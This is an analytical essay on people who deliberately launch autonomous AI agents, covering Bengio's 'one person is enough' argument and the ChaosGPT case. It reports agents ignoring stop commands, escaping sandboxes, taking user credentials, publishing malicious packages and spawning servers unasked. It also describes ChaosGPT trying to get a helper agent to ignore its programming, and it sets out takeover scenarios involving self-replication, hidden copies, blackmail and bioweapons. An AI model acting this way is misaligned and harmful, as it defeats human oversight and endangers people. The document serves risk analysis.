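# People who deliberately launch autonomous AI as a route to rogue AI

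## What it means to launch an autonomous AI on purpose

A rogue AI is an autonomous AI system that acts harmfully and nobody can reliably direct or stop. Most writing on the subject concerns accidents, in which a company builds a system that turns out to pursue unintended goals and can no longer be switched off by the time anyone notices. A more direct route is for a person to start a system knowing that it will act on its own, and then give up control of it.

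*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers the deliberate launch of autonomous AI in about a page, under the heading "Unleashing AI Agents", in its chapter on malicious use rather than its chapter on rogue AIs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators could spot a runaway AI from public information, leaves out AI systems that human attackers direct. An AI that somebody launches and then does not direct doesn't fit neatly under either malicious use or rogue AI, and seems to have had less attention than either.

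### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. If someone asks it how to earn money online, it writes some advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals. Someone can turn a model into an agent simply by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, telling it what happened, and asking again. The paper describes this as a weakness of its own proposal, an AI that would explain the world without acting in it, because a bad actor could use the same loop to turn that AI into an unguarded agent.

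A program, which developers call a harness or scaffolding, runs the loop. It includes the goal in the model's input at each step. It connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and carries out the actions the model's output calls for. It also stores notes, because a model can take in only so much text at a time and the full record of a long job may not fit.

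The goal can be very vague. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, observe that users of recent agents need only write something like "make money" and the agent works out the procedure. With that goal, the model might propose a search for freelance programming jobs. The harness runs the search and returns the listings. The model picks one and writes some code, the code fails, the error message goes back in, and the model writes a correction. (To say that an agent has a goal is only to say that its actions tend towards some outcome. It implies nothing about wishes or feelings.)

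Whether a person monitors what an autonomous AI does can depend on a setting. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models in harnesses with a built-in step where a person approves each command. They turned this step off by choosing what they call "YOLO mode".

What an agent can do depends on its tools as much as on the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A chatbot without tools is close to that position, but the same model can do much more with a funded account and permission to run code.

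### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine the strength of each connection in its neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and charge users to send text to the model and get text back, which lets the company cut off access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, from hacking to fraud, that the company found among its own users and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

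An open-weight model has no such switch. The developer publishes the file, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models, and each download becomes a copy on a machine that the developer cannot reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, treats such releases as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A user can also undo much of a model's safety training by training it a little further on harmful examples. The same report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a person who wants no supervisor gives up some capability, though not very much.

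Someone may still be able to stop an agent built on open weights, because it runs on a particular computer, which has an owner and an electricity bill. Halting an agent is a separate problem from recalling a model, and the outcome of a deliberate launch depends on whether the agent can be halted.

### The definition

A deliberate launch means knowingly starting an AI agent that has its own goal to pursue, without keeping effective control over it. The launcher is the person or group that does this.

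To launch an autonomous AI knowingly, a person has to know that it will take actions without asking, but doesn't have to foresee which ones. Somebody who installs an app without knowing that it contains an agent has not launched one on purpose. The goal also has to be open-ended, meaning that no particular event completes it and the agent always has a next step. Making money, staying in operation and spreading a message are open-ended goals, but booking a flight is not.

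Control is the hard part of the definition because people use "autonomous" for two properties, and agents often have one without the other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins AI to blockchains, calls them intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it works out its own steps, and execution autonomy if it keeps running even when people want it to stop. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can still stop most of them by shutting down a server. According to the survey, giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet does not change that.

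Qu and colleagues describe a scale of how execution autonomy could grow. At the lowest level, the operator supplies the agent's accounts and computing, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. At a higher level, the agent's expected revenue covers its running costs, so it needs no sponsor, but shutting down its host machine still ends it. This stops being true once the agent can start new copies of itself faster than other people can take them down, a condition they write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. At the highest level, the agent also revises its own tools and code when conditions change. They call this level "launch-and-detach" because the agent continues even if its operator loses interest or disappears. They acknowledge that no agent has reached it yet.

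A launcher can also design an agent to be outside their control from the start. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on what becomes of agents whose owners die, describes agents that run inside sealed hardware and generate their own cryptographic keys there. The person who deploys one cannot read its state or sign anything in its place. According to the paper, people usually build these agents to earn money.

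Other launchers never had control to give up, because the agent works faster than they can follow or copies itself to places they cannot trace. A person who leaves an agent running overnight can stop it in the morning, but that counts as effective control only if the harm takes longer than a night. There is no sharp line, and some real cases will be borderline.

Several kinds of case resemble a deliberate launch but don't count as one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used the company's coding agent to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victim organisations and ransom demands of 75,000 to 500,000 dollars. The agent did skilled work, but the hacker was running the scheme. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for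 testing software. Such an escape is a failure of control, not a decision to give it up. The experiment by Air and colleagues comes closer to a deliberate launch. They gave an agent one instruction to break into a server and copy itself onward, and did not intervene while it did so three times. But they had set up every target machine, and they ended the run when they chose. Publishing a model's weights doesn't count either, because a file of weights has no goal until somebody gives it one.

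Automaton, an open-source project by a developer who goes by Sigil, fits the definition more closely. It is described as a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "No human operator required", which must pay for its own computing or stop existing. Anyone who starts one as described knows what it is and gives it an open-ended goal. How much control that person keeps depends on who can still switch off the server.

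### Meaning to launch and meaning to harm

The definition doesn't require an intent to harm because it has to cover cases like Automaton, where nothing in the description suggests that the maker wishes anyone ill. Someone who burns brush on a dry, windy day lights the fire on purpose, just as an arsonist does, but without meaning to cause damage. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, arguing that releasing a powerful enough agent could bring mass destruction even if nobody had told it to hurt people. The launcher's intent matters a good deal to a court and to anyone estimating how many launchers there might be, but it may have much less effect on the outcome.

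The motives fall roughly into three kinds. The first is a desire to cause mass harm. An agent beyond control is an odd weapon for this, because it may turn on the attacker's own side and nobody can call it off as part of a bargain. Anyone with demands, including most criminals and most people who commit political violence, has reason to prefer an AI that obeys. The motive fits the presumably few people who don't much care who gets hurt.

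Others would welcome the end of human control for its own sake. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues point out that such people could release a self-preserving AI as an end in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes people who grow attached to AI systems and try to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. Someone who launches an AI for this reason might not expect any violence.

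People are reckless if they know that the agent will act alone and launch it anyway for profit, curiosity or a joke. Some will not grasp the size of the risk. Others will decide by what Bengio and colleagues call their "own personal calculus" that the risk is worth taking, although most of the people exposed to it had no say. Qu and colleagues expect the early self-funding agents to pay a share of their income to the developer, which gives developers an ordinary commercial reason to build them. They also expect some people to release agents as experiments, and mention two existing projects that have some features of such agents. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete.

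Nobody knows how common each motive is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes significant uncertainty about how many people hold such motives and whether they could direct an AI to act on them. Still, recklessness seems to be the most common of the three, because it requires no unusual beliefs and people are already building agents meant to run without their involvement.

### Why an innocent goal is not enough

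Even if most launchers mean no harm, their agents may still do harm, because very different goals call for some of the same means. An agent told only to make as much money as possible earns nothing after somebody shuts it down, so staying on helps, as do more funds, more computing power and spare copies on other machines. These are instrumental subgoals, which nobody asked for but which serve almost any final goal. As LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, puts it, "you can't maximize profit if you're turned off." Bengio and colleagues think that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever the initial goal, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) adds winning people's trust and influencing decision-makers to the list of useful means. These arguments are about what would help an agent, so they predict its behaviour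 only if it plans well enough to find those means and its training has not ruled them out. Training is the weaker safeguard in a deliberate launch, because a launcher with open weights can remove it.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents can already do some of what a launcher would need, but they are bad at other parts of it. In tests that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip broke into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of itself there in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Agents were much worse at earning money. *OpenLife* (2026) left agents to sustain themselves on the open internet, and the first income one earned unprompted was 5 dollars, on day 85, from a stranger who bought its book of essays. Both results date from the first half of 2026, and models have improved since.

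So the means exist in part, and at least the reckless motive is easy to find. It is less clear whether people with the worst motives have ever had the skill to act on them, what became of the programs that people did release, some of them decades before language models, and how to assign blame when a launcher never wanted the damage. People also disagree about whether this kind of harm is misuse, in which a person uses an AI for a harmful end; misalignment, in which the AI's goals differ from those its developer or user intended; or neither. How much to worry also depends on whether a deliberate launch is likely to come before an accident, and how much it adds to the danger from accidents. Much of that depends on how many launchers it would take, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, has argued that one is enough.

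## Bengio's argument that one person is enough

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. He explains in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he used to think superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut that to 5 to 20 years. His argument that one person is enough comes from his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He set it out almost like a proof, with definitions, hypotheses and numbered claims, which makes it fairly easy to see where somebody could disagree.

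### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can meet this definition without having harmed anyone yet or escaped anyone's control. An AI that faithfully carried out a mass murderer's orders would count. The definition is broader than the usual one, under which a rogue AI is one that nobody can reliably direct or stop, so the argument covers people who would keep control of their AI as well as people who would give it up.

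Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because the brain is itself a biological machine. He thinks anyone who rejects this has to believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what a brain is made of and not only on the computations it performs. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally become more intelligent than a human. It could read the whole internet, and copies of it could run on many machines and pool what they learned. It could also use far more energy, since a brain runs on about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips runs on roughly a million watts.

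The rest of the argument builds on these hypotheses.

| Step | What Bengio concludes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously | Both hypotheses, plus existing methods for training AI to pursue goals |
| Claim 2 | Such an AI is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it avoids harming humanity | The definitions of "potentially rogue" and "autonomous" |
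| Claim 3 | Someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people know the principles of superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2, plus the possibility of getting the goals wrong |
| Conclusion | One or a few "genocidal humans" are enough | Claim 3, a recipe and hardware that many people can get, and at least one person with the will and the skill to use them |

For Claim 2, Bengio gives the example of an AI that somebody asks to fix climate change. It might design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle to fixing the climate and the instructions were not clear enough about what counts as harm. He admits that harm may not follow in every case and claims only that nothing rules it out.

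Claim 3 depends on goals going wrong. For accidents, Bengio supports it by pointing to two decades of research that have not produced a reliable way to align AI with human values. The claim needs much less support when the launch is deliberate, because he expected people to state goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give an AI a terrible goal by typing it in. A reader who thinks alignment will turn out to be easy can therefore reject most of the case for accidents but still has to answer the argument about deliberate launches.

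### Why he calls it the fastest route

Bengio acknowledges the objection that showing someone could build a rogue AI does not show that anyone will. He answers that some people already want to kill on a large scale, and he mentions anger at injustice, the actions of sociopaths, psychotic episodes, and hatred that comes from racism, conspiracy theories or cults. The damage is currently limited because such people are somewhat rare and a single person generally lacks the means to do anything catastrophic to humanity as a whole. A public recipe for rogue AI would provide those means, leaving only the rarity of such people as a limit. Nuclear weapons never did this, because they take huge amounts of money and expertise, and one bomb destroys one city or region.

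Bengio then asks how long it would take someone to use the method for building a rogue AI once it exists. An accident requires a developer to build a powerful system for some other purpose, give it a slightly wrong goal, and fail to notice or correct the problem in time. Someone who wants the catastrophe can skip all of that, which is why Bengio calls intentional building the fastest route.

Bengio's argument rests on the number of steps, though, and he offers no evidence about dates. It also begins at the point when the recipe becomes available to a person with bad intentions. By then, the companies that discovered the recipe will have been running powerful systems for some time, and they could have an accident first.

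Solving alignment would not stop someone from deliberately launching a rogue AI. Alignment can mean getting an AI to do what its designer intends, which would help a genocidal designer as much as anyone, or getting it to respect human life whatever its designer intends, which a genocidal designer could leave out. Bengio makes a similar point about AI that only answers questions and has no goals. He is quite confident that people could build such a system safely, but somebody could still run it in a loop as an agent, as the program Auto-GPT already did with ChatGPT in 2023. He concludes that a recipe for safe AI isn't enough without political and social conditions that make people follow it.

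The 2023 post also describes accidental routes to rogue AI. An AI with an ordinary goal may adopt harmful subgoals, as when a military system meant to destroy an enemy's computer networks treats the enemy's people as obstacles. An AI may find a way to control its own reward signal and then act mainly to keep receiving the reward, which researchers call wireheading. Competition between companies and between armies may also favour more autonomous systems, even if nobody wants a dangerous one.

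Nobody wants the outcome in any of these cases, so better techniques and information would help, but they would do little to stop someone who wants the harm. Bengio regards the accidental routes as less well understood, but by 2026 there were real incidents to study. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he discusses agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He traces this behaviour to how companies train their models, not to anyone deliberately launching a rogue AI.

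### Are there people with both the will and the skill?

People who can build advanced AI rarely want to kill everyone. If no one has both the ability and the intent, Bengio's argument fails, even if the method for building it is public.

Seven years before Bengio's post, Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a malevolent AI on purpose in *Unethical Research* (2016). They noted that researchers had published hundreds of papers on making AI safe but, as far as they knew, none on how someone might make it dangerous. They wanted AI safety researchers to publish possible attacks so that others could prepare for them, as security researchers do, but they held back details that would help an attacker.

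Most of the eleven, such as armies, governments, corporations, hackers and "villains trying to take over the world", would want an AI that obeys. Doomsday cults are different, since an uncontrolled AI might suit them perfectly well. So are depressed people who want to die by means of AI and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. The list also includes criminals who want a system to act in their place so that they avoid responsibility, which gives them a reason to keep their distance from it. People who deny that AI is risky appear as well, because they might ignore precautions in order to prove their point. They would be reckless launchers, with no wish to hurt anyone. (The last entry is unethical AI safety researchers, who might create a problem in order to get funding for solving it.)

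Pistono and Yampolskiy think it is important to know how common such attempts will be, but they give no estimate. The list shows that motives are easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that anyone has both the motive and the ability.

Bengio replies that technical ability will matter less and less, because people can now instruct an AI without knowing how to program, and anybody can download software without a licence or an ethics check. Pistono and Yampolskiy had similarly expected that open-source AI could let people without much technical skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one. But they also recognised that the people who fix software have historically outnumbered those who attack it, and left the question open.

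In the 2023 post Bengio also proposes reducing the number of genocidal people through less inequality, better education and mental health care for everyone on Earth. These would be good things anyway, but they fit awkwardly with his conclusion that one person is enough, since cutting the number of such people from a thousand to ten would still leave more than enough. Some people go much further and consider a world government that watches every citizen second by second. Bengio rejects that, partly because he doubts it would work. He expects such a government to focus on staying in power.

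### Defenders will have AI too

A larger gap in the post is that none of Bengio's three claims accounts for defenses run by other AIs. By the time one person can launch a superhuman AI, governments and companies will presumably have superhuman AIs too, and probably more of them. An AI that could have overwhelmed the world of 2023 might not get far in a world where other AIs are constantly repairing software, screening for new diseases and tracing stolen money. To get from a rogue AI to a catastrophe, Bengio must also assume that the AI does its damage before anyone can stop it.

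That premise could be true in a few ways. Attack might be easier than defence, so that protecting everyone from a pathogen would take a much more capable AI than designing it. Defenders might be unable to build an AI they trust. Or they might be able to build one but hold back out of caution or respect for the law, while the launcher does not.

Bengio responds to this objection in the FAQ. He agrees that AI could help with defence, for instance in cybersecurity and pathogen detection. But he says defenders would probably first need safe and aligned AI, which nobody knew how to build. He also doubts that existing defences would hold. They were designed for attacks in which a human carefully writes a single piece of code, but an AI could launch many different programs at once.

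Bengio worries most about a sudden jump, in which somebody finds a better algorithm, runs it with the huge amounts of data and computing that companies already use, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. For a while, nobody else would have anything comparable. He compares being in charge of such a system to holding dynamite, and he wants a committee to decide what to ask of it so that no individual can decide alone.

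Bengio would limit access only to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Safe systems could stay available and help with defence, which is his reply to the objection that limits on access would leave fewer good AIs to fight a bad one. He accepts that the limits would slow progress, but thinks this may be good because it gives society time to adapt. He also expects rogue groups that work in secret to have less money and fewer top scientists, which would help the defenders.

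A few months later, Bengio (2023) developed the defensive side in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that regulation will never be foolproof and that humanity therefore needs a "Plan B". He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build defensive AIs and share their results among themselves but not with the public. Rogue AIs will probably draw on the latest published research, so unpublished research could keep the defenders ahead. If one of the laboratories produced a rogue AI, deliberately or not, that AI would face several good ones at least as capable as itself.

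The reply about a sudden jump is reasonable, but it seems to involve a different launcher from the original argument. In the 2023 post, the recipe is public and almost anyone could use it. Just after a jump, only the people who built the new system have it, and they work at an organisation with enormous computers. A lone launcher would have to be one of them or steal the system almost at once. That could happen, and Bengio's committee looks like a sensible precaution against it, but it involves perhaps a few hundred people rather than every hacker in the world. By the time the recipe is public, defenders have had it for a while too.

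The version of Bengio's argument with a public recipe depends on attack being easier than defence, or on defenders being unable or unwilling to use AIs of their own. Pathogens are probably the best example of an attacker's advantage, since an infection can spread while people are still making the vaccine. It is harder to tell which side has the advantage in software, because the same AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. One person may well be enough to start a rogue AI, but whether that is enough for a catastrophe depends on how far ahead the defenders are and how much the attacker can do before they react.

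### The price of computing

A recipe might also require more computing power than any individual can afford. In 2023 companies were training their best models on clusters of about 10,000 chips, and they have spent far more since. Bengio allows for this by saying the danger grows if the code and hardware become accessible to many people, which he expected falling hardware prices to help bring about. The FAQ's poll about the overall risk similarly describes a hypothetical superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.

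Bengio's better answer is that a launcher doesn't have to train anything. He predicted that any hacker would be able to take an open model and write the general instructions that precede every conversation, telling it to pursue anything from a little money to genocide. A company would then pay for the expensive training, and the launcher would pay only to run the model. Open-weight models have since made much of this true.

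Running an agent still costs money, and the amount of computing affects how dangerous the agent is. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that more dangerous plans take more computing to work out. They expect an AI with more computing to be more likely to escape human control and to do more harm once it has. By the same reasoning, an agent on one rented machine should be less dangerous than the same model spread across a company's data centre, at least until it gets more machines. The price of computing suggests that a lone launcher would begin with an older model and less hardware than the people trying to stop it, but it doesn't refute Bengio's argument.

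### How the argument has changed since 2023

In the 2023 post, a genocidal person asks an AI to destroy humanity. In the 2025 restatement by Bengio and colleagues, a person instead gives an AI the goal of preserving itself. To be certain that nobody could switch it off, the AI would do best to stop depending on people and then make sure they could not interfere, in the extreme case by eliminating them. If it still needed human labour, it could pay people or quietly influence political leaders.

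This version adds many more possible launchers. Besides successionists and people who would accept the risk for money, the paper includes well-intentioned people who want to interact with something more like a human. People readily see consciousness in machines and feel empathy for them, and according to the paper, this could be enough to make someone give an AI a survival goal. If that is right, it matters less that skilled people are rarely genocidal, because the launcher doesn't have to be genocidal.

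The change also has a drawback. The 2025 argument relies on the theory that a capable agent will seek power as a means to its goal, because an instruction to survive doesn't mention harming anyone. The 2023 argument doesn't need that theory, since the person tells the AI to kill people. People who doubt the theory therefore have more reason to accept the earlier argument.

Bengio's recent lists of dangers don't treat deliberate launches as a separate category. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three kinds of catastrophe: "destructive chaos from weak actors", concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He gave nearly the same list in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, with misuse by terrorists as the example of what weak actors might do. A case in which a terrorist starts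 an AI and then gives up control of it would belong under both misuse and loss of control.

He spoke about the case more directly in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. By then he had become more optimistic about avoiding accidents. He had spent about eight months on the mathematics of Scientist AI, his design for an AI that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own, and he believed he could make such a system extremely unlikely to cause harm through goals nobody gave it. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people losing control of AI.

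But Bengio said the mathematics offers no protection against bad people. Somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the safeguards, or just tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and he thinks this would be equally dangerous. He proposes international agreement because he doesn't believe a technical remedy exists.

Typing an instruction to destroy humanity takes no skill. In 2023, Bengio cited ChaosGPT as evidence that someone would do it. The agent's maker had given it that instruction, although Bengio described ChaosGPT as a joke for now.

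## ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity

Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. The program, which anyone could download, ran a language model in a loop so that it could act as an agent. A user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals, and Auto-GPT worked toward them. Richards had built it for jobs such as developing a business idea and carrying it out step by step, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Six days after the release, somebody posted a video of ChaosGPT, a modified copy that had been told to destroy humanity.

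### What the agent did

The anonymous user named the agent ChaosGPT and gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its main goal was to destroy humanity. Its other four goals, according to The Decoder, were to dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and live forever. The user also switched on continuous mode, in which Auto-GPT carries out each action without asking for approval. Auto-GPT's user guide includes a warning that an agent in this mode may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The same warning appeared on the user's screen with a yes-or-no question, and the user typed "y", according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

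Accounts differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder reports that the agent ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets other programs send text to the company's models. Hendrycks and colleagues imply in their 2023 overview that it was GPT-4 with its safety filters bypassed. Auto-GPT worked with either model, but The Decoder's account is more specific and probably right.

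At each step, the model produced text under four headings: thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism. The program then carried out the next action and added the result to the model's input. The program could browse the web, read and write files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents. Futurism, a technology news site, transcribed the first round from the video. Under "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. The plan was to search Google for them, write an article about the results and work the weapons into a long-term strategy. Under "criticism", the model wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents.

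The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent then started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT next generated a plan to trick the helper by telling it to ignore its programming. That failed too, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

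According to the model's output, getting such a bomb would take more power than the agent had, and the best way to gain power was to manipulate people on Twitter. The plan included a note to stay within the law while manipulating them.

ChaosGPT's account posted two tweets on 5 April. One was a question about what would happen if ChaosGPT got a Tsar Bomba. The other was a promise to eliminate human beings, described as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". The account had 19 followers when Vice first wrote about it.

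In a second video, the model's output put the more achievable goals first. According to the output, destroying humanity might take power and resources that the agent did not have, so it would start with manipulation, by replying to comments on its tweets and looking up manipulation techniques. The plan was to conceal its true intentions, but the account then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with hashtags for domination and control. On 9 April it began trying to recruit internet personalities, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. The account had about 2,600 followers by the time Vice published *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, probably owing more to press coverage than to the agent's research on manipulation.

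The case has no clear ending. The first video stops after about 25 minutes. One poster in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wondered whether the agent was even running. Nearly all the evidence comes from videos and tweets that the user chose to publish, so it is hard to tell how long the agent ran or how much the user left out.

ChaosGPT only partly fits the definition of a deliberate launch. The user knew what they were starting and gave it open-ended goals, but they could end the program by pressing Ctrl+C. The agent searched Google and tweeted, so it was unlikely to do much damage before the user stopped it.

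### Why it failed, and what has changed

ChaosGPT was very bad at planning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from April 2023, describes agents of that time as struggling with long-term plans and repeating their own mistakes. Auto-GPT was not much better at ordinary work. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it got distracted, went round in loops and left things half finished. Mowshowitz said it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then conceded that some people found it useful for market research. ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence of how hard its goals would be for a better agent, because an agent unable to run a small business was never going to get far with global dominance.

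Planning is a much smaller obstacle in late 2026. Agents tested by Air and colleagues copied themselves to a weak server, which takes several steps in the right order. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects public reports of agents misbehaving, includes a coding agent that proposed making dummy software packages for educational purposes. It then obtained the user's credentials and published malicious packages to NPM, a live registry from which programmers download code. Both tasks were short and had a clear end, however. Destroying humanity would presumably be a very long project, and agents have done worse at long projects, as their tiny earnings in the *OpenLife* experiment suggest.

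ChaosGPT also couldn't break into anything. The poster on OpenAI's forum was not scared of agents like it, because most critical systems have passwords and the AI had no advantage in getting past them. That was reasonable in 2023. It is much less so now that models like Anthropic's Mythos can exploit real vulnerabilities, although breaking into a server doesn't give anyone a nuclear bomb.

The agent had no persistence either. The same poster believed that its memory existed only in its helper agents, so that "when the laptop is off, the whole thing stops". The remedy was a database to store the memory, and the poster was already building an agent that could run forever. By 2026 people routinely ran agents on rented servers. *Scheming in the wild* includes a report of an agent called JARVIS, which had too many tasks and set up a second agent on such a server without asking its user. Keeping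 an agent running is therefore easy as long as somebody pays for the server, but it is harder when other people want to stop it. Nobody has yet built the "launch-and-detach" agent that Qu and colleagues describe.

Every step that ChaosGPT took needed a request to OpenAI, so the company could have stopped it by cancelling one account. Providers of closed models can still cut off agents this way, and Anthropic was still cutting off malicious users in August 2026. People who launch agents can now avoid this by running an open-weight model, though they give up some capability. An agent may also be able to open its own accounts. *Scheming in the wild* describes another case in which an agent ignored repeated commands to stop, signed up for an email service with its user's address and began obtaining an API key for itself.

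Safety training got in the way only once, when the helper agent refused to do weapons research that the main agent had been willing to do a few minutes earlier. If The Decoder is right that the model was GPT-3.5, it refused in one role and complied in the other, which suggests that the refusal depended on how the prompt presented the task. Models still refuse at times, and even the open-weight models tested by Air and colleagues did so in some runs. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a launcher can train much of this behaviour away. A refusal may well deter someone who wants to make a funny video on a commercial service, but it is a poor defence against a determined person willing to spend a weekend getting around it.

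### From "destroy humanity" to "survive and spread"

Hendrycks and colleagues described ChaosGPT in 2023 as "merely a warning", because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They used it to introduce the argument that many people might want to release a more capable one. They wrote that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population, and that people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want revenge. The 3 percent figure does little to show how many people would launch such an AI, since it measures a type of personality and the great majority of people with it never try to kill anyone.

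In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also discuss ChaosGPT, under loss of control. They call demonstrations of this kind "impotent", but think they hint at what a more sophisticated agent might attempt if somebody told it to "survive and spread". According to the 2023 overview, ChaosGPT couldn't do either.

Telling an agent to spread may be more dangerous than telling it to "destroy humanity", though it sounds milder. ChaosGPT had no sensible next action after learning about the Tsar Bomba. An agent told to spread can always try to get onto another machine, and it can easily check whether it has succeeded. It would harm people later, if it found that they were in its way.

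In the scenario, the agent copies the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It steals money to fund larger projects and places copies of itself in scattered data centres. It also gets into cameras and private messages to blackmail or manipulate people who oppose it. The paper then describes a more direct route, using the humanoid robots that companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes. An agent that hacked enough of these could use them to make and release biological weapons, then take its time rebuilding the world's infrastructure under its own control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "one simplified baseline" and think other plans could be faster and need fewer robots.

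The part about money and copies is easier to believe, because human criminals already steal cryptocurrency and agents have copied themselves in tests. But the comparison with North Korea is incomplete, because North Korean hackers work for a state that can protect them from foreign police, while the agent's copies would run on machines whose owners could switch them off. The owners would have to find every copy, however. The part about robots depends on machines that were still rudimentary in 2025, and on an agent taking over many of them before anyone reacts.

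The paper gives a reason why defenders might be slow. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists. An AI that finds flaws for the defenders is not much use if nobody can install the fix. For old infrastructure, this is fair grounds to doubt that defensive AI will keep pace. The argument applies less clearly to the data centres where the agent would have to run, because their owners can update their systems more easily.

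Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that "all it takes" is for one individual to unleash a capable agent without safeguards. Most of the difficulty lies in whether the agent is capable enough. If an agent can do everything in the scenario, one person launching it is enough, but ChaosGPT provides no evidence about when such an agent will exist or what obstacles it would face.

### A joke or a demonstration

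Many people took ChaosGPT as a joke. When a user on Auto-GPT's Discord server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", the reporter at Vice disagreed. The only account ChaosGPT followed on Twitter was OpenAI's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also says that the person behind ChaosGPT may have been joking. Someone who seriously wanted to end humanity would have had little reason to post the attempt on YouTube. The menacing output is weak evidence to the contrary, since Vice was probably right that it echoed science fiction and other human writing.

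Others were more interested in the user. Mowshowitz argued that even a very stupid instruction will be among the first things people try, and that they will make it worse on purpose. Mowshowitz's answer to the common question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity was that humans are going to tell it to. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* had been imagining complicated disasters in which an AI hides its real goals until it can win, and was "absolutely floored" to realise that "some idiot" would just build a ChaosGPT-5 in ten minutes. The Center for AI Safety linked the case to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to happen too often when many people can each take it alone.

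Both readings can be true, because one is about the user's intent and the other is about the user's actions. Even if the user was joking, a more capable agent would have received the same five goals.

The ChaosGPT joke was funny partly because it was harmless. The user could see that Auto-GPT was no threat to anyone, and many people who would happily have run ChaosGPT in 2023 would not run an agent that might succeed. We therefore can't infer from this case how many people would give the same instruction to a dangerous agent. Even people who would not knowingly run a dangerous agent may fail to recognize one if agents improve gradually and people still think of them as the clumsy programs they tried a year or two earlier.

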